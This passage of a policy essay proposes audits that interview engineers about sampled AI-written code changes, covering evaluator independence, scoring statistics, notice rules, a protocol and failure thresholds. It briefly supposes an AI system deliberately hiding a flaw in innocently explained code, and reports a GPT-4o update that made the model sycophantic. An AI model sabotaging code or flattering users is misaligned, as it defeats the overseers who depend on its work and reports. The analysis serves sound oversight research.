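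OpenAI's current terms would make an explanation audit difficult. MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other employees. A random sample of changes would quickly lead to engineers who aren't on the approved list.

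Apollo faces an even bigger obstacle to publishing a pass rate. Under terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The main evidence in an explanation audit is what employees say, so if OpenAI declined to confirm the result, Apollo could disclose that OpenAI had declined but probably couldn't publish the pass rate.

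### How independent are they?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and too many personal connections to the companies it evaluates. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself under the standards for financial auditors.

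METR's first assessment at Anthropic supports part of this criticism. It examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research, and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict then reviewed the member's work. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions.

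Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states at the top. Readers know about the redactions, the job offer and the cancelled check because METR was free to disclose them. That freedom is a safeguard only if the evaluator is willing to displease the company it is assessing.

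OpenAI's pilots raise similar questions. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says that it takes no payment, but that OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused, and an unredacted version of its findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The possibility of being bought by a client also gives an evaluator an unusually strong reason to stay on good terms with it. Mowshowitz passes on a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

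An explanation audit needs less discretion than these assessments, which should make it harder to interfere with. The agreement can fix the sampling frame, the number of interviews and the publication date before anybody knows the result. A pass rate reveals little that would help a competitor, so a developer would struggle to justify redacting it. The agreement should bar the developer from redacting the overall rate, the rate for high-stakes changes and the number of cancelled interviews. If the developer stops the audit early, the assessors should be able to publish what they have.

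### The problem of competence

An independent assessor also needs to be able to tell a good answer from a bad one. An outsider can learn the code for the data loader's retry rule by reading the file, but would find it harder to learn that the team tried stopping the run last spring and lost two days of training, or that "storage" at this company means three different systems. Without that background, they may fail an engineer for a correct answer that isn't in the key, or accept a made-up answer given confidently.

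The people most likely to know enough to assess the explanation are the team that owns the neighbouring code, the engineer's former teammates and perhaps the manager who requested the change. They are also the least independent people available, since some may have built on the change themselves and would not want to learn that nobody understands it.

An evaluator who has spent a year inside the company will know its systems well, but may also have become friendly with the engineers and so less impartial. Rotating staff every year or so limits this, as does a cooling-off period before an evaluator can take a job at the company. Both measures waste some of the knowledge the evaluator has gained.

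An outside assessor can have an AI model explain the code in minutes, but the same model may have written it. For example, an AI-written loader might rely on the assumption that the storage library always returns either a complete shard or an error, when under heavy load the library sometimes returns part of a shard with no error. If the assessor uses the same model to draft the answer key, the key will probably contain the same assumption. An engineer who repeats the AI's summary would then get full marks, while one who has seen truncated shards and says the loader can let them through would get a zero.

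Running the code won't necessarily catch a wrong assumption about storage in the model's answer key. If the model also writes the simulated storage for the test, the simulation will return complete shards or errors, as the key assumes. The assessors need to test against the real storage system, or at least have a person check every guarantee that the key relies on.

Using a model from another developer reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of questions, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Larger, more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. The questions were exam-style, so the figure may not carry over to explanations of code. A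 developer will also hesitate to send its training code to a competitor, but it could instead run a model with downloadable weights on its own machines.

### Mixed panels

A mixed panel pairs a colleague from another team with an outsider. The colleague supplies the background and corrects factual mistakes in the answer key, and the outsider can ask the naive questions that colleagues are embarrassed to ask. They should each mark the explanation before discussing it, or the outsider will tend to defer to the person who knows the code.

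The panel also needs a rule for disagreements. Suppose both assessors have the error rates from the earlier scoring example (they pass 90 per cent of engineers who understand and 40 per cent of those who don't) and make their mistakes independently. If both must pass an engineer, 81 per cent of those who understand will pass, and 16 per cent of those who don't. This separates the two groups better than one assessor can, but it fails almost a fifth of the engineers who understand. For a published estimate, the better separation is worth the extra failures, because the assessors can correct for known error rates. For a decision about one change, a third person should settle the disagreement.

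In practice, the assessors' mistakes won't be fully independent. Two colleagues are more likely to share a blind spot than a colleague and an outsider, which is another reason to use both colleagues and outsiders as assessors.

### Re-scoring by a second body

Having colleagues assess every change and a second body re-score some of the interviews takes less outside time. METR (2026) did something comparable when it reviewed an Anthropic risk assessment, which argued that the company's models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer to a staff survey as a negative one, an error that readers couldn't have found from Anthropic's summary alone. It also considered the survey weak evidence, and agreed with Anthropic's conclusion only because of other evidence.

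Here is how re-scoring would work for an audit of 200 changes. The colleagues pass 150 and fail 50, for a rate of 75 per cent. Once they have locked their marks, the outside body draws 40 of the passes and 20 of the failures at random and scores the recordings without seeing the colleagues' verdicts. It agrees with 32 of the 40 passes (80 per cent) and would have passed 2 of the 20 failures (10 per cent). The corrected pass rate is:

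0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 62.5%

This treats the outsiders' marks as correct. The 95 per cent interval is about 52 to 73 per cent, roughly as wide as it would be with 78 interviews scored entirely by outsiders. So the colleagues' 200 interviews add less precision than one might hope, and the main benefit is the 12.5-point correction. Knowing that somebody may check any pass they award could also, by itself, make the colleagues stricter, if the Gujarat auditors are a guide.

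Re-scoring can miss cases where colleagues who want an engineer to pass ask easy questions, because the recording will contain only good answers. The outside body should therefore contribute at least one question to every interview, or sit in on a few chosen at random. Interviewing the engineer again is less useful, because the first interview will have taught them what to look up.

This cost comparison uses the earlier assumptions about staff time and the $200 hourly rate. It also assumes that outsiders need four hours per change, whether they attend the interview or re-score it, because they have more to learn than colleagues.

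| Arrangement for 200 changes | Outside hours | Total hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two colleagues | 0 | 750 | $150,000 |
| Two colleagues, with outsiders re-scoring 60 | 240 | 990 | $198,000 |
| One colleague and one outsider | 800 | 1,250 | $250,000 |
| Two outsiders | 1,600 | 1,750 | $350,000 |

The hours required from outside assessors matter more than the money. METR's first assessment at Anthropic took its staff roughly 1,100 hours, assuming a 40-hour week. Having two outsiders assess every change would take more than that each quarter for one audit at one company.

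A sensible compromise is to have a mixed panel assess the 60 high-stakes changes, so that outsiders hear every engineer whose change could do serious damage. Two colleagues would assess each of the 140 ordinary changes, and outsiders would re-score 40 of them. This takes 1,060 hours, 400 of them from outsiders, and costs $212,000. The developer can start with colleagues alone while it works out the questions, but it shouldn't publish a pass rate until an outsider has checked a random sample of the scores.

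## Do notice, preparation and AI help change the result?

Re-scoring a recording can reveal that an assessor was lenient, but not that an engineer learned the answers the evening before. An engineer who fails a surprise interview might pass after an hour with the code, and might answer almost any question with an AI system's help. The developer therefore has to set rules for notice, preparation and AI use before it can interpret the pass rate.

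### Which kind of knowledge each duty needs

Suppose an engineer approved the data loader's retry rule six weeks ago and has barely thought about it since. On the four-question rubric, the marks might look like this:

| Question | No preparation | After an hour's reading | With an AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Rationale | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Limits | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Prediction | 0 | 2 | 2 |
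| Result | Fail | Pass | Pass |

An hour of reading the code doesn't improve the mark for rationale, because the code doesn't contain the team's reasons. An AI system can search old session logs for those reasons and run the code to check a prediction, so full marks in the last column may reflect the AI's ability more than the engineer's.

To stop a failing training run, an engineer needs to know some things without preparing first. During a storage outage, the rule skips a shard every seven seconds, so it would skip about 500 more if the engineer spent an hour working out why data is missing. The engineer could pause the run and study the code afterwards, but only if they recognise that something is wrong. They need to know only a few things immediately: what a failure looks like, how to stop the run, and what would be lost by stopping it.

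Engineers usually have more time when they approve a design, so it is fair to let them read before the test. They should still be able to judge the design without AI, because their approval is supposed to be a check on the AI's proposal. For routine repairs, such as fixing a plotting script, engineers will have AI help, so it makes sense to allow it in the test. However, an AI system may repeat its own mistakes when it explains code it wrote.

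### What inspections show about notice

*Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys* (Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues, 2017) reports a Danish trial that randomly assigned 23 public hospitals to announced or unannounced inspections. All 23 received a date for a meeting with the inspectors. At 11 hospitals, the inspectors arrived two days before the meeting, as the managers expected. At the other 12, they came about three months early. Teams of a doctor and a nurse produced 16,202 usable ratings of compliance with 113 indicators.

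Hospitals fully complied in 96.0 per cent of ratings at surprise visits and 96.5 per cent at announced ones. The estimated difference was 0.6 percentage points, with an interval from 2.5 points lower at surprise visits to 1.3 points higher. The researchers had expected surprise visits to double the share of ratings that showed a shortcoming, from 5 to 10 per cent. Ratings from the same hospital were more alike than the researchers had planned for, which made the trial less precise, but the interval still rules out a five-point gap.

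However, the announced hospitals had little reason to prepare. The results were to stay private and had no effect on accreditation, so managers may have carried on as usual.

Notice may matter more when the result has consequences. According to *Factors affecting effectiveness of food control inspections in food production establishments*, unannounced inspections in Finland were 2.4 times more likely than announced ones to end in one of the two lowest grades. The visits were not randomly assigned, though, and inspectors may reserve surprise visits for places they already distrust. *The impact of hospital accreditation on quality measures* describes a hospital whose performance rose steeply before an accreditation survey and dropped immediately afterwards.

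Unannounced inspections can also change behaviour. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) studied patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans, at 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012. It compared patients admitted during a Joint Commission survey with those admitted in the three weeks before and after it. Of the patients admitted during a survey, 7.03 per cent died within 30 days, compared with 7.21 per cent of the others. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points (interval 0.01 to 0.22). In major teaching hospitals, the death rate was 5.93 per cent in survey weeks and 6.41 per cent otherwise, and the adjusted gap was 0.38 points (0.03 to 0.74).

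The improvement disappeared when the inspectors left. In Harvard Chan School's *Patients’ chance of dying decreases during hospital inspections*, Barnett compared the effect to drivers slowing down when they see a police officer. It isn't clear what staff did differently, because infections, deaths after cardiac arrest and the other safety measures didn't clearly change.

An engineer can learn one retry rule much faster than a hospital can change its routines, so advance notice could affect an explanation audit more than it affected the results in Denmark. If assessors named 200 of 12,000 changes a day ahead, engineers would study only those 200, and the sample would no longer represent the rest. The pass rate would then estimate how many changes engineers can learn on request rather than how many they understand.

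Some regulators give partial notice. The Dutch health inspectorate announces the theme of a coming round of visits and says they will take place over the next few months, but doesn't give the dates, according to *Publication of inspection frameworks*. Australia requires hospitals to accept assessments at short notice, for example 48 hours, according to *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals’ Patient Safety*. A developer could combine the two approaches by announcing the audit to everyone, giving each engineer 48 hours' notice of an appointment, and naming the change to be explained only when the interview begins.

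### Does expecting a test make people learn?

People who know about a test may pay more attention from the start. In *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021) ran three experiments, each with 172 people, on offloading, or using a tool to spare one's memory. Participants copied 20 arrangements of 12 pictures on a tablet. They could see only the original or their copy at any one time, so people who kept looking back were relying on the screen instead of memory. Later they had to rebuild the arrangements from memory.

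In the third experiment, the researchers forced half the participants to look back for every picture. They also told half of each group about the memory test in advance. The average number of pictures that people put in the right place, out of 12, was:

| | Not told about the test | Told about the test |
|---|---|---|
| Free to choose how often to look back | 4.7 | 5.2 |
| Forced to look back for every picture | 1.8 | 4.2 |

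Among people forced to offload, the warning more than doubled the score, bringing it close to that of the others, but they took 45 seconds per arrangement instead of 35. The warning made no clear difference to people who could choose how to work. In the second experiment, where everyone could choose, people who knew about the test and still relied heavily on the screen remembered less, so expecting a test doesn't always undo the harm.

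An engineer whose AI system writes every line is in something like the forced condition, which is encouraging. But remembering where a picture went is very different from explaining a retry rule, and these participants were certain to be tested. In the sample of 140 ordinary and 60 high-stakes changes, each ordinary change has a 1.25 per cent chance of selection and each high-stakes change has a 7.5 per cent chance. Still, an engineer responsible for 60 ordinary changes in the quarter would have about a 53 per cent chance of being questioned about at least one, which may be enough to change habits.

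Oertel and colleagues hid their comprehension test by telling participants that the experiment concerned code quality and efficiency, so that nobody would study the code unusually closely. A developer can hide an audit from its engineers only once. It should draw its first sample from changes that engineers merged before they heard about the audit, then compare the result with a later round. With 200 interviews in each round, the comparison would probably miss a rise of less than about 13 percentage points, and any rise it did detect could have a cause other than the audit.

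### Rehearsed answers and AI help

Merge gates are easy to cheat because nobody watches the person taking the quiz. In the Hacker News comments on dkamm's post about PR Quiz, *A GitHub Action that quizzes you on a pull request*, several people proposed an AI tool to answer the questions, and another suggested submitting a change that deleted the quiz.

An operating systems course at Bar-Ilan University in Israel used stricter conditions. *Explain Your Code* (Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion, 2026) describes the course's AI system, which examined 247 students on their own programs in 546 sittings. Students could use AI to write the programs but not during the examination. They sat at a locked workstation with their code on the screen and had 16 minutes to type answers to three questions. The AI examiner wrote the questions during the sitting about particular lines of code, and could ask what would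 happen if the input or the code changed.

These examinations revealed differences between students that automatic tests missed. On the second exercise, 99.4 per cent of the submissions scored at least 90 out of 100 on the tests, while the same students' examination scores ranged from 15 to 93. Students could have told each other what to expect, because question topics recurred and the sittings took place over several weeks. Later students didn't score higher, but this is weak evidence against rehearsal, because the better students may have booked earlier. Sarne and colleagues didn't test how well someone could score by memorising an AI's explanation, and no human examiner scored the same students for comparison.

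A fresh prediction question limits how much rehearsal helps. Suppose engineers have heard that a 20-second outage makes the loader skip shards 40 and 41. The assessor asks instead what would happen if the last wait were eight seconds rather than four. The loader would now give up on shard 40 after 11 seconds and read shard 41 successfully at 22 seconds, so it would skip only one shard. An engineer who has only memorised the old answer will get this wrong, but one who can work out the new answer has learned the rule and deserves the marks.

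The assessors can't invent such questions during the interview, because they have to finalize the answer key beforehand. But a short script can calculate the answers to a dozen variants, and the assessors then draw two at random when the interview begins.

People who understand a change may still answer unfamiliar questions about it badly. *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (Akbar, Challen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of about seventy computing educators. Some had seen students break down on counterfactual questions about work they had done themselves. They warned that a poor answer may reflect weak communication as well as weak understanding. Engineers should therefore be free to type, talk or sketch, in whichever language they explain things best. The Bar-Ilan students could choose between Hebrew and English, and could revise a typed answer before submitting it.

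The timing of the interview matters too. On the day of the merge, an engineer may still remember the work in detail, but problems often appear much later. If the assessors wait several months, other people may have rewritten the code or built on it. Waiting two to eight weeks is a reasonable compromise, and it gives the assessors at least two weeks to write the answer key. The longest delay in the coding experiments was 48 hours, so the developer should record the time between each merge and interview and check whether engineers score lower on older changes.

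### Consequences for staff

The Bar-Ilan results suggest that one short interview is weak evidence about a person. This is another reason to report only team results, besides the risk that engineers will hide what they don't understand. A student's scores on two exercises correlated at only 0.31, although some of the variation must reflect real differences in how well the student understood each program. In 58 cases, students retook the examination on the same exercise, and 45 of them improved, with a median gain of 11 points overall. Some had probably learned more in between, but students who ask for a retake often scored unluckily low the first time. All five students who appealed against their examination score succeeded.

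The case for consequences is strongest for high-stakes changes. If an audit finds that nobody can explain a change to the training data and the company does nothing, the company has left a known danger in place. The Danish trial also suggests that people may not bother to prepare when nothing depends on the result. One commenter in the PR Quiz discussion would consider firing developers who failed often. Someone replied that those developers would soon have AI answer for them. Cheating this way is harder with an assessor in the room, but engineers who fear the consequences of failing could still refuse responsibility for difficult changes or pass them to junior colleagues.

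When nobody can explain a change, the consequence is better attached to the change. Tavantzis and colleagues recommend treating a missing explanation during code review as a gap to close before merging, not as grounds for rejecting the change. After a merge, the developer can likewise stop anyone from building on a high-stakes change until somebody can explain it, and withdraw the change if nobody can. The practitioners in their review also adjust their expectations to the risk. One wants especially strong human ownership of code that handles authentication, payments or data deletion, and another accepts shallower understanding of short-lived prototypes.

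When the developer suspends a change, colleagues will easily guess who failed, so the developer shouldn't promise secrecy. It can promise that the result won't affect pay, promotion or performance reviews. However, an engineer who fails on two separate high-stakes changes should stop approving such changes alone until they pass, because approving them requires understanding them. Some will see this restriction as a punishment, and they will have a point. It should also prompt a manager to ask whether the engineer has too many changes to review.

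### A protocol

1. The developer runs the first round on changes merged before staff knew about the audit. This gives a baseline that the expectation of a test can't have raised.
2. It then tells everyone that any AI-made change may come up two to eight weeks after the merge, and that high-stakes changes are six times as likely to be chosen. The offloading experiments give some reason to hope that this will make engineers study their changes more carefully.
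3. Engineers get 48 hours' notice of the appointment and learn which change it concerns when they arrive. This allows them to plan their day without studying only the sampled change.
4. The assessor first describes a symptom and asks what the engineer would do, with the code closed, because stopping a failing run depends on recognising the problem. The engineer then opens the code, as they could at work, but has no AI or prepared notes that could supply the answers.
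5. The interview includes two prediction questions drawn at random from a dozen variants, so that a leaked answer is of little use. Engineers choose how to give their answers, because the audit isn't a test of public speaking.
6. A random 80 of the 200 engineers get an hour to study and then answer new questions, half of them with AI and half without. This is closer to the conditions for approving designs and making repairs. The developer reports these results separately, since the first interview will have shown engineers what to study. If each second round takes 2 hours and 40 minutes of staff time in total, this adds about 213 hours. The margin of error on the difference between the two halves would be about 19 points, so only a large effect of AI help would show.
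7. Only the first interview counts towards the pass rate. Retakes tend to produce higher scores even when nobody has learned anything.
8. An engineer who fails on a high-stakes change can appeal, and has a second interview within two weeks, because a single result is unreliable. Meanwhile nobody builds on the change unless a colleague can explain it, because the risk doesn't depend on whose fault the gap is.
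9. Individual results stay out of pay and performance reviews, so that engineers have less reason to bluff. The one personal consequence, after failures on two separate high-stakes changes, is to lose the authority to approve such changes alone.

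## What can the results show, and what can they not?

Suppose a developer follows this protocol and reports that 80 per cent of its AI-made changes passed. The figure estimates the share of changes that the responsible engineers can explain and predict. Many readers will take it to mean that people at the company understand its systems and could step in if the AI went wrong. That conclusion requires four inferences from the scores, and there is little evidence for the last two.

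| Inference | Evidence it needs | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| From scores to understanding of the sampled changes | Assessors' error rates, measured on people whose understanding is already known | Classroom studies of rubrics, but no audits |
| From the sample to all AI-made changes in the period | A random draw from a complete list | Well-established sampling theory, though a complete list will be hard to build |
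| From the changes to the system | Tests of how changes behave together | A few published incidents, which suggest that this inference can fail badly |
| From understanding to the ability to oversee | Signs that people notice trouble and have the time and authority to act | Research on automation and code review, none of it linked to audit scores |

Bodkin and colleagues warn that if a pilot of their scheme found no gaps in staff's understanding, the staff might understand their work well or the test might be ineffective. Interviewing people coached to bluff would help to separate these explanations, because a test that passes the bluffers is not sensitive enough to detect poor understanding.

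### Changes that fail together

An engineer can understand a change without knowing what it will do in combination with others. Suppose five engineers are responsible for one change each to the training system:

- the data loader's retry rule, which skips a shard after seven seconds of failed reads and logs its name;
- a script that clears the log whenever it reaches 200 names;
- an hourly alert that goes off if the log holds more than 100 names;
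- a nightly job that reloads every shard named in the log;
- a new file order that groups shards by language.

All five engineers can explain their own change, so the audit would record five passes out of five. Suppose storage then fails for half an hour between two of the hourly checks, and the loader skips 257 shards. The script deletes the first 200 of their names. The alert finds only 57 and does not go off, and the nightly job reloads those 57. The run loses the other 200 shards, possibly most of the text in one language, and nobody gets a warning.

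Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a similar case in its coding agent, Claude Code. In March 2026, the company released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Because of a bug, it cleared the reasoning on every later turn too, so Claude kept working without a record of why it had chosen its actions. The change passed several human and automated reviews, as well as tests. A separate change to how the product displayed reasoning hid the bug in most command-line sessions, and engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Whoever was responsible for the display change could have explained it perfectly without suspecting that it would hide the bug.

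Changes can also cause problems in combination when none of them contains a bug. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model too eager to please users. The update combined changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial individually, but together they may have tipped the model towards sycophancy.

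Sampling more single changes won't show whether engineers understand how changes work in combination. A quarter's 12,000 changes make about 72 million pairs, and the chance that a sample of 200 contains both changes in a particular pair is about 1 in 3,600. The assessors can instead take some of the sampled changes, pair each with another recent change that uses the same files or data, and ask the engineers responsible for the two changes to explain together what the combination will do in a stated case. They should report these results separately, since a joint question is harder. This still leaves out combinations of three or more changes and connections that nobody has noticed.

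### From understanding to oversight

Oversight requires control as well as understanding. Chan and colleagues warn that a company able to oversee its AI may still fail to do so, through negligence or to save money.

Engineers may also lack the time to review changes carefully. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that had set a goal of doubling output with AI. The number of pull requests roughly tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share of pull requests on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. These reviewers may have known enough to object to a bad change, but with twice the load they had less time to do so.

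*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing agents degrades the abilities that oversight requires, and lists fatigue, complacency and cognitive overload among the problems to prevent. An audit interview can't measure these effects, because the engineer gives one change their full attention. Drills would provide better evidence. The developer could stage a fault during an ordinary working week and record whether anyone notices, how long that takes, and whether they stop the run.

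### Rare and hidden flaws

Suppose 12 of the quarter's 12,000 changes are dangerous. A simple random sample of 200 has only about an 18 per cent chance of including at least one of them, because the chance of missing all 12 is about (1 − 200/12,000)¹², or 82 per cent. Raising the 18 per cent to 95 would take about 2,650 interviews. If the developer's rule has correctly placed all 12 among the 800 high-stakes changes, a random sample of 60 of those has a 61 per cent chance of including at least one.

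The interview may not reveal a dangerous change even when the sample includes one. An engineer can correctly explain how the change works and still share the assessors' mistaken belief that it is safe. If an AI system deliberately hid a flaw, it probably did so in code with an innocent explanation, and that explanation may end up in the answer key. Staged sabotage attempts better test whether a company would catch such a flaw, and automated review can at least cover every change.

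Bodkin and colleagues designed their audit to find a widespread loss of understanding, which audits detect much more easily than occasional failures. They calculate that if a quarter of all contributions would fail, 17 randomly chosen audits have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5 per cent would fail, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance.

A single failure is weak evidence of poor understanding, because assessors make mistakes. Even if every engineer understands their changes, assessors who wrongly fail 10 per cent of them will record at least one failure in 17 interviews 83 per cent of the time. The developer should instead use the failure rate to judge how well its engineers understand their changes.

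### Ranking people and companies

If an engineer passes on two changes out of three, the 95 per cent confidence interval for their pass rate is 21 to 94 per cent, which is almost no information. If one engineer understands 90 per cent of their changes and another understands 60 per cent, the better engineer has the higher score after three interviews each only about two thirds of the time. That figure assumes that their changes are equally hard to explain, which is unlikely if the company gives its hardest work to its best people.

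Two companies' pass rates can differ for reasons that have nothing to do with their staff. Even for a simpler measure, the share of Anthropic's code that AI writes, published estimates vary with what is counted. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the share at more than 80 per cent, while the company's leaders have publicly estimated 90 per cent or more. The higher figure includes scripts and experimental code, whereas the lower one counts only lines merged into production that the company can attribute to Claude.

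A company with more accurate assessors can report a lower pass rate than another company whose engineers understand their changes equally well. Suppose engineers at each of two companies understand 70 per cent of their AI-made changes. At the first, assessors pass 90 per cent of explanations when the engineer understands the change and 40 per cent when the engineer doesn't, so the company reports a pass rate of 75 per cent. At the second, assessors pass 95 per cent and 10 per cent respectively, so the company reports 69.5 per cent.

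A fair comparison would need the same rules for the sampling frame, the same pass mark and the same outside assessors at both companies. If there aren't enough assessors to cover both, separate groups could score the same recorded interviews about open-source code to check that they apply the same standard.

### Do people need to understand each change?

Some people would reject these audits because they think a company can safely use changes that nobody on its staff could explain. Programmers did something similar when they stopped writing machine instructions by hand. Chan and colleagues point out that high-level languages, which hide those instructions, let people build more complicated programs and still get roughly the behaviour they want. They use the comparison to suggest that AI could improve oversight, and don't conclude that people can do without understanding. *When AI Builds AI*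 (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that some observers see AI research tools as similarly mundane, like using a spreadsheet instead of paper.

AI systems are also becoming good reviewers. Anthropic has Claude check proposed changes to its codebase, and found in a retrospective analysis that these checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service. When Anthropic tried its review tool on the change that caused the Claude Code incident, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when given access to all the relevant code, but the older Opus 4.6 didn't. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, but the share of reverts, which undo earlier changes, did not rise.

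The comparison with programming languages has a weakness, though. A compiler follows published rules, and programmers have had decades to check whether it follows them correctly. A request to an AI system leaves many choices open, such as how long to wait before skipping a shard, and somebody has to judge those choices. Programmers who never look at machine code still understand their own programs. The comparison justifies letting engineers ignore details that a reliable tool handles, but not approving a program whose logic nobody knows.

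Anthropic's figure is hard to use as evidence for either side. Claude would have caught only a third of the bugs in the analysis, but every one of those bugs had already got past the company's engineers. The figure therefore can't show how many other bugs the engineers caught, or whether they would do better than Claude on the same code.

Automated review may also relieve people less than its supporters hope. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which 82 per cent of 2,590 respondents had used AI for review. The results, which were only correlations, didn't support the idea that AI review makes it easy to keep up with the volume of changes. Bodkin and colleagues argue that AI review should not replace human understanding until there is a strong safety case, an evidence-based argument that a system is safe. They note that even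 groups trying to fully automate AI research accept that safety is an unsolved problem.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people can't approve every action an agent takes, and recommends requiring human decisions at set points that depend on an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Developers could relax these requirements for agents that prove reliable. This is the most sensible approach on present evidence, and it makes the pass rate for high-stakes changes much more important than the overall pass rate.

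People who think human understanding is unnecessary would still have to show that automated review catches serious faults, including deliberate sabotage, about as often when nobody understands a change as when somebody does. They would also have to show that the reviewing model doesn't share the blind spots of the model that wrote the code, and that staff can still restore a system when both models are wrong. People who think understanding is necessary would have to show that, even with the best automated review in place, changes whose engineers pass the audit cause fewer or shorter incidents than equally difficult changes whose engineers fail, and that this benefit is worth the engineers' time.

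### Reading the pass rate beside other measures

A pass rate of 70 per cent could be alarming or tolerable, depending on how often the AI makes mistakes and how much the company lets it decide. A developer should therefore publish the rate alongside the frequency of defects in AI-made work, the time people spend on review, and the share of high-stakes decisions made with AI. These three are among the metrics Chan and colleagues propose.

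| Pass rate | Other measures | Likely explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Falling | Defects steady, more high-stakes decisions made with AI | The company increasingly depends on the AI being right |
| Falling | Defects rising, less review time per change | Staff are approving more than they can check |
| Steady | Defects rising | Changes are interacting badly, or the questions are too easy |
| Rising | Less review time per change | Changes are easier to follow, or engineers have learned what assessors ask |

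Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-generated pull requests in a GitHub dataset received no review. When people did get involved, they often steered the agent instead of writing a separate evaluation, so a count of formal reviews may not capture what they did. A low average review rate can also reflect sensible priorities. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), projects that merge work without review did so for 69 per cent of agents' pull requests about tests but only 25 per cent of agents' bug fixes, which suggests that they choose what to review by perceived risk.

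Audits could show which easier-to-collect measures deserve attention. Bodkin and colleagues suggest comparing audit results with possible proxies for understanding, such as how long and how often people inspect an agent's output. If engineers who spent less than a minute on a change usually failed to explain it, the developer could monitor inspection time every day and hold interviews only once a quarter.

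### What should happen at a threshold?

A developer or regulator could decide in advance what a low pass rate will trigger. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does this for the examinations that licensed reactor operators take to requalify. According to the NRC's *Technical Basis for Licensed Operator Requalification Significance Determination Process* (2025), inspectors document a problem at a threshold of 20 per cent and start a supplemental inspection at 40 per cent. An NRC inspection manual applies the 40 per cent threshold to the failure rate among either individual operators or crews. The agency based these numbers on expert judgement and says that operating experience has since supported them.

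An AI developer shouldn't simply copy the percentages. Reactor operators train for their examinations, whereas the experiments on AI-written code suggest that engineers might fail on 20 to 60 per cent of changes. But it could copy the use of two levels, and the practice of starting from judgement and then checking it against experience. For high-stakes changes, a reasonable first version might be:

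| Failure rate | What the developer does | What a regulator does |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20% | Has someone learn each change that failed | Receives the figures |
| 20% to 40% | Looks for a common cause and limits how many such changes each engineer may approve | Requires outsiders to re-score part of the next audit |
| Above 40% | Stops merging AI-made changes to the affected systems until engineers can explain the existing ones | Inspects the company and can delay releases that depend on those systems |

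Bodkin and colleagues would go further after repeated failures. They would suspend a unit's authority to release anything and require it to roll back the affected releases.

The rule also has to specify who bears the burden of proof. In the earlier example, 24 of 60 high-stakes changes failed, which is exactly 40 per cent, with an interval of 29 to 53. A regulator that had to prove the rate was above 40 per cent couldn't act on this result, while a developer that had to prove it was below 40 per cent would need no more than 16 failures in 60. The developer should carry the burden for high-stakes changes, because it can always pay for more interviews. The rule should also specify whether to correct for scoring errors, since the correction could raise this failure rate from 40 to 60 per cent.

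A threshold gives the company a reason to want easier questions. He and colleagues advise pairing any target with other signals. The interviews with coached bluffers could serve as one, because if bluffers begin to pass more often, the audit has become easier.

### Do failed changes cause more trouble?

Nobody has tested whether changes that fail an explanation audit later cause more trouble than those that pass. A developer could test this by following the audited changes for six months and recording how many it reverts, how many contribute to incidents, and how long each problem takes to find and fix. The people who trace incidents to changes shouldn't know which changes passed.

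Reverts alone would be a poor measure. He and colleagues warn that reverts miss defects, incidents and maintenance problems. In *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production*, Tran, Lewis and colleagues (2026) linked AI-generated code at a large company to a 5 to 8 per cent increase in the use of computing resources, an increase that might never lead anyone to revert a change. Better understanding could also raise the number of reverts, because an engineer who understands a change may spot a fault sooner and revert it.

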